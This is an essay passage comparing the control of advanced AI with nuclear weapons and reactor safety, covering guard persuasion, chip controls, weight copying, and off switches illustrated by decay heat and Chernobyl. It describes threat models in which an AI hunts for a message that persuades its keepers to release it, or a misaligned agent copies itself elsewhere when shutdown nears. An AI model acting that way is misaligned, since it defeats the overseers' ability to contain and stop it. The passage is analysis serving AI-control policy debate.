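A safety figure such as one in a million may be less reassuring for an AI than for a nuclear weapon, because an AI could look for ways around its restrictions. Engineers can estimate the chance that a fire will defeat a weapon's locks because a fire doesn't look for their weakest point. Suppose that one in a million of the messages an AI could write would persuade its keepers to release it. An AI choosing messages at random would almost never write one of these, but an AI looking for one might write it on its first try.

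An AI's ability to persuade people also affects how well guards can check each other. American rules require at least two trained and screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. If one guard in 1,000 would misuse the weapon, and the guards' faults are independent, only one pair in a million would consist of two such people. But two guards who read the same persuasive message from an AI may make the same mistake for the same reason, in which case the second guard adds much less protection.

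Aguirre cites nuclear technology as a precedent for setting limits on AI, but he explains why AI is harder to control. AI systems learn how to achieve goals without explicit instructions, so their makers can't reliably predict what they will do. This objection to the analogy is strongest for a capable agent and doesn't apply to an AI that can't act.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

South Africa built fewer than one bomb a year because its enrichment plant produced the uranium slowly, but copying an AI model takes only as long as copying a large file. South Africa's inspectors could also check that all the weapons-grade uranium supplied to the bomb-makers had come back. An inspector who watches a company delete a model has no similar way to check whether an employee or a spy has already copied it.

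However, anyone who copies the file still needs computers to run it. Defenders of the analogy therefore concentrate on hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose controlling advanced AI chips much as governments control the materials for nuclear weapons. They also expect rival states to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, because training such a system would take a data centre too large to hide. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

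The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, supports restrictions on chips but doubts that sabotage would be enough. Developers presumably keep backups, so an attack might delay them by only a few months. They might also be able to hide their computers if they accepted lower efficiency. Several states, including North Korea, have built nuclear weapons because they correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop them.

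Inspectors would also find it harder to decide how many chips are dangerous than how much uranium is. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a weapon. Better designs can use less, but physics sets a minimum. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve, so a number of chips that seems safe this year may not be in three years. Most advanced chips also do legitimate work, which inspectors can't easily tell apart from dangerous work.

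Still, advanced chips are scarce, and large data centres are easy to see. Inspectors can learn a lot from satellite images even without access to a site. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, but it noticed that builders began another extension at Yongbyon in mid-September 2026 and finished the outside by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). It is harder to tell what goes on inside a building. The agency identified the second enrichment plant only after North Korean state media had published photographs of the interior, and neither discovery stopped the work.

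Knowledge survives in both cases. South Africa destroyed its weapon designs, but the engineers who had built six bombs still knew how to do it. A 1993 law made it a crime for any South African to help develop nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that South Africa also still had about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under IAEA inspection, enough for six more bombs of the old design.

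If a company deleted a model but kept its data, programs and data centre, it could train a replacement, just as South Africa could make new bombs from its uranium. Either effort would take time, and inspectors might notice the work. A hidden copy of the weights would remove most of that delay, because anyone with suitable hardware could start using it at once.

### What the owner gives up

A bomb can be valuable to its owner without ever leaving its vault. South Africa's government planned to keep other countries uncertain about whether it had nuclear weapons. If anyone threatened its territory, it would privately tell powers such as the United States that it had them, and if that didn't help, it would announce them publicly or test one underground. It never went beyond maintaining uncertainty, which a locked bomb could do as well as an unlocked one.

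A paralysed AI earns its owner nothing, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call it safe but useless. The owner loses income every day the restriction stays in place, and so always has a reason to relax it, while a general gives up little by locking a bomb in peacetime. An oracle is more like the locked bomb because it keeps some of its value while restricted, although an agent would usually earn more.

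On the other hand, states value their stored bombs so much that they rarely agree to destroy them. North Korea, for example, considers its status as a nuclear power irreversible. A company would have little reason to keep a model it was sure it would never run again, but few companies could be sure of that if the model had been very expensive to train. Many would probably keep a copy in case someone found a way to make it safe.

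Dangerous and useful parts are also easier to separate in a bomb than in an AI. South Africa let ordinary industry use the machine tools that had shaped its bomb components, and a civilian project took over part of the enrichment plant's building. Nobody can remove an AI's ability to find software flaws for attackers while leaving its ability to find them for the people who repair them, because both depend on the same skill.

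Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't remove its ability to fulfill them. Mowshowitz pointed out that no existing model could completely resist users who tried to talk it out of refusing, and that developers didn't know how to build one that could without making it much less useful. A model's means of acting are easier to separate from its other abilities. The owner of the Lisbon travel assistant can take away its stored payment card without making it any worse at planning an itinerary.

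### A reactor is harder to switch off than a bomb

A working AI is more like a nuclear reactor than a stored bomb because, like a reactor, it is useful only while it runs. A stored bomb is already off and its guards only have to keep it that way, but a reactor's operators have to stop a running process while customers depend on its electricity and every hour of shutdown costs money.

Reactors have an emergency shutdown system that drives control rods into the core. The rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going, and in most designs the reaction stops within seconds. The core still produces heat, however, because the split uranium atoms leave radioactive fragments that continue to decay. This decay heat is about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power immediately after shutdown, between 1% and 1.5% after an hour, and about 0.4% after a day.

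For a large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.4% is 12 megawatts, which could boil away about 400 tonnes of cold water a day. Operators therefore have to keep cooling the reactor long after switching it off. At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three reactors that were running. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

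The programs that a stopped AI agent leaves running on other machines are a problem similar to decay heat. Dylan Baker told Hall that it was "reductive" to talk about a single switch for such a complex web of connected technologies. Decay heat is easier to handle in one respect, because engineers know how quickly it falls and can plan the cooling in advance. To prepare for stopping an agent, its operators would need a complete record of what it had started and a way to stop each item separately.

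The Chernobyl disaster shows that an emergency shutdown can make matters worse. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet power station were running a reactor at very low power for a test, with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. At 1:23:40 a.m. somebody pressed the emergency button, and the rods began moving down into the core.

Each rod had a section of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed water out of the lowest part of the core, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in. Within a few seconds, power rose to many times the reactor's normal maximum, and the reactor exploded.

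The button had worked in ordinary conditions. Its flaw became dangerous only when operators pressed the button with almost all the rods withdrawn and the reactor already unstable. Engineers had noticed the flaw at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl. An AI company could likewise test its off switch every week on a system that was behaving normally and learn little about how the switch would perform in a crisis. For example, an agent stopped while moving a hospital's records might have deleted the old copy without finishing the new one. If a misaligned agent learned that a shutdown was coming, it might use the remaining seconds to copy itself elsewhere.

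In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl to argue that a process that feeds on itself can get out of control faster than its operators can respond, and that AI developers understand their systems much less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors. The second point matters more for an off switch. After the accident, engineers could work out what the graphite had done, redesign the control rods and cut their insertion time from about 18 seconds to 12. Other reactors of the same type then ran for decades. The engineers could make these changes because they had a good theory of what happens inside a reactor and had time after the explosion to use it.
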